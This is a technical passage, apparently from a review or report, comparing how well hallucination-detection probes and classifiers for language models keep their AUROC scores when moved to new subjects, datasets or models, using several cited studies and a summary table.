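A detector can fail on new questions even when the model stays the same. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) built a transfer matrix across subjects instead of models. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in certain layers of a language model are enough to predict its wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi looked for such neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, separately for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code.

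The average AUROC was 0.783 when detectors were trained and tested on the same subject, and 0.563 when they were tested on a different one. All five models showed the drop. Errors on code were hard to predict even after training on code (0.585), but the averages without code are 0.823 and 0.590, so the result doesn't depend on it. Detectors transferred best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Some transfers scored far below chance. In one model, the neurons that signalled errors about code signalled correct answers about morals (0.210).

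Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each kind of knowledge has its own hallucination neurons, but their classifiers may simply have learned patterns specific to one task or dataset. The six subjects were also six different tasks, from open trivia questions to labelling the mood of financial news and finding security holes in code. A classifier could learn which label a model tends to get wrong in one task, which would not help it predict errors in another. It also had to choose among at least 322,000 neurons using about 1,000 questions, so it could easily pick up chance patterns in one dataset. When the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, the sets of chosen neurons overlapped by less than half on average.

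Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between datasets that are more alike in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* They trained linear probes on the hidden state of one model, Gemma-3-4B, just before it began to answer. When they tested probes on a different collection from the one used for training, AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 across nine collections of medical questions, and from 0.759 to 0.709 across five collections in which the answer is in a supplied passage. Transfer between the two kinds of task was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.500 in one direction and 0.489 in the other.

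Training on several collections helped. A medical probe trained on eight collections scored 0.627 on the ninth, nearly the same as a probe trained on the ninth itself (0.637). Using only 250 of the 2,560 coordinates raised its score to 0.689. Random sets of 250 averaged 0.678, so most of the gain came from using fewer coordinates rather than from choosing the right ones. A probe with fewer coordinates is less able to fit the peculiarities of its training collections.

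Jafar and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushes a probe to do equally well on every source, which is similar to the aim of CHORD's training. The medical probe scored 0.669 with the penalty and 0.691 when trained the same way without it. CHORD's gain from holding out source models is much larger, but it warrants an equally strict check.

Three studies changed the model and the dataset separately, so the effects of the two changes can be compared directly. The rows for GURI and LOS-Net cover the two sets of questions that the models answered from memory. In the new-dataset comparison for Itkin's detector, the test set is the same as before, but the detector was trained on a different collection.

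| Detector | Nothing new | New model | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hidden-state detectors | | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| CHORD | | 0.804 | 0.780 |
| LOS-Net | 0.771 | 0.582 | 0.696 |
| GURI | 0.822 | 0.698 | 0.733 |
| Itkin's detector | 0.840 | 0.808 | 0.744 |

Ordinary detectors that depend on the target's internal signals lose more performance on a new model than on a new dataset, and so do LOS-Net and GURI. Itkin's detector, which works from the text, loses more on a new dataset. CHORD loses about the same amount on each, although its two tests used different training data. The pattern makes sense because a new model changes the internal signals much more than it changes the text.

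How much a detector's performance drops on a new dataset depends on how much that dataset differs from its training data. When GURI moved between questions answered from memory and questions with a passage, its AUROC was only 0.529 with the model unchanged, far worse than after a change of model alone. But Xiao and colleagues' pooled assessor kept all of its ranking ability when it moved to another test of general knowledge, and lost only its calibration.

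When both the model and the dataset changed, GURI averaged 0.621 on the questions answered from memory, and the target's own confidence averaged 0.623. The trained detector was therefore no better than a summary of token probabilities. The insurance company would be in this position if it trained a detector on public benchmarks and applied it to a new model's answers about its policies.
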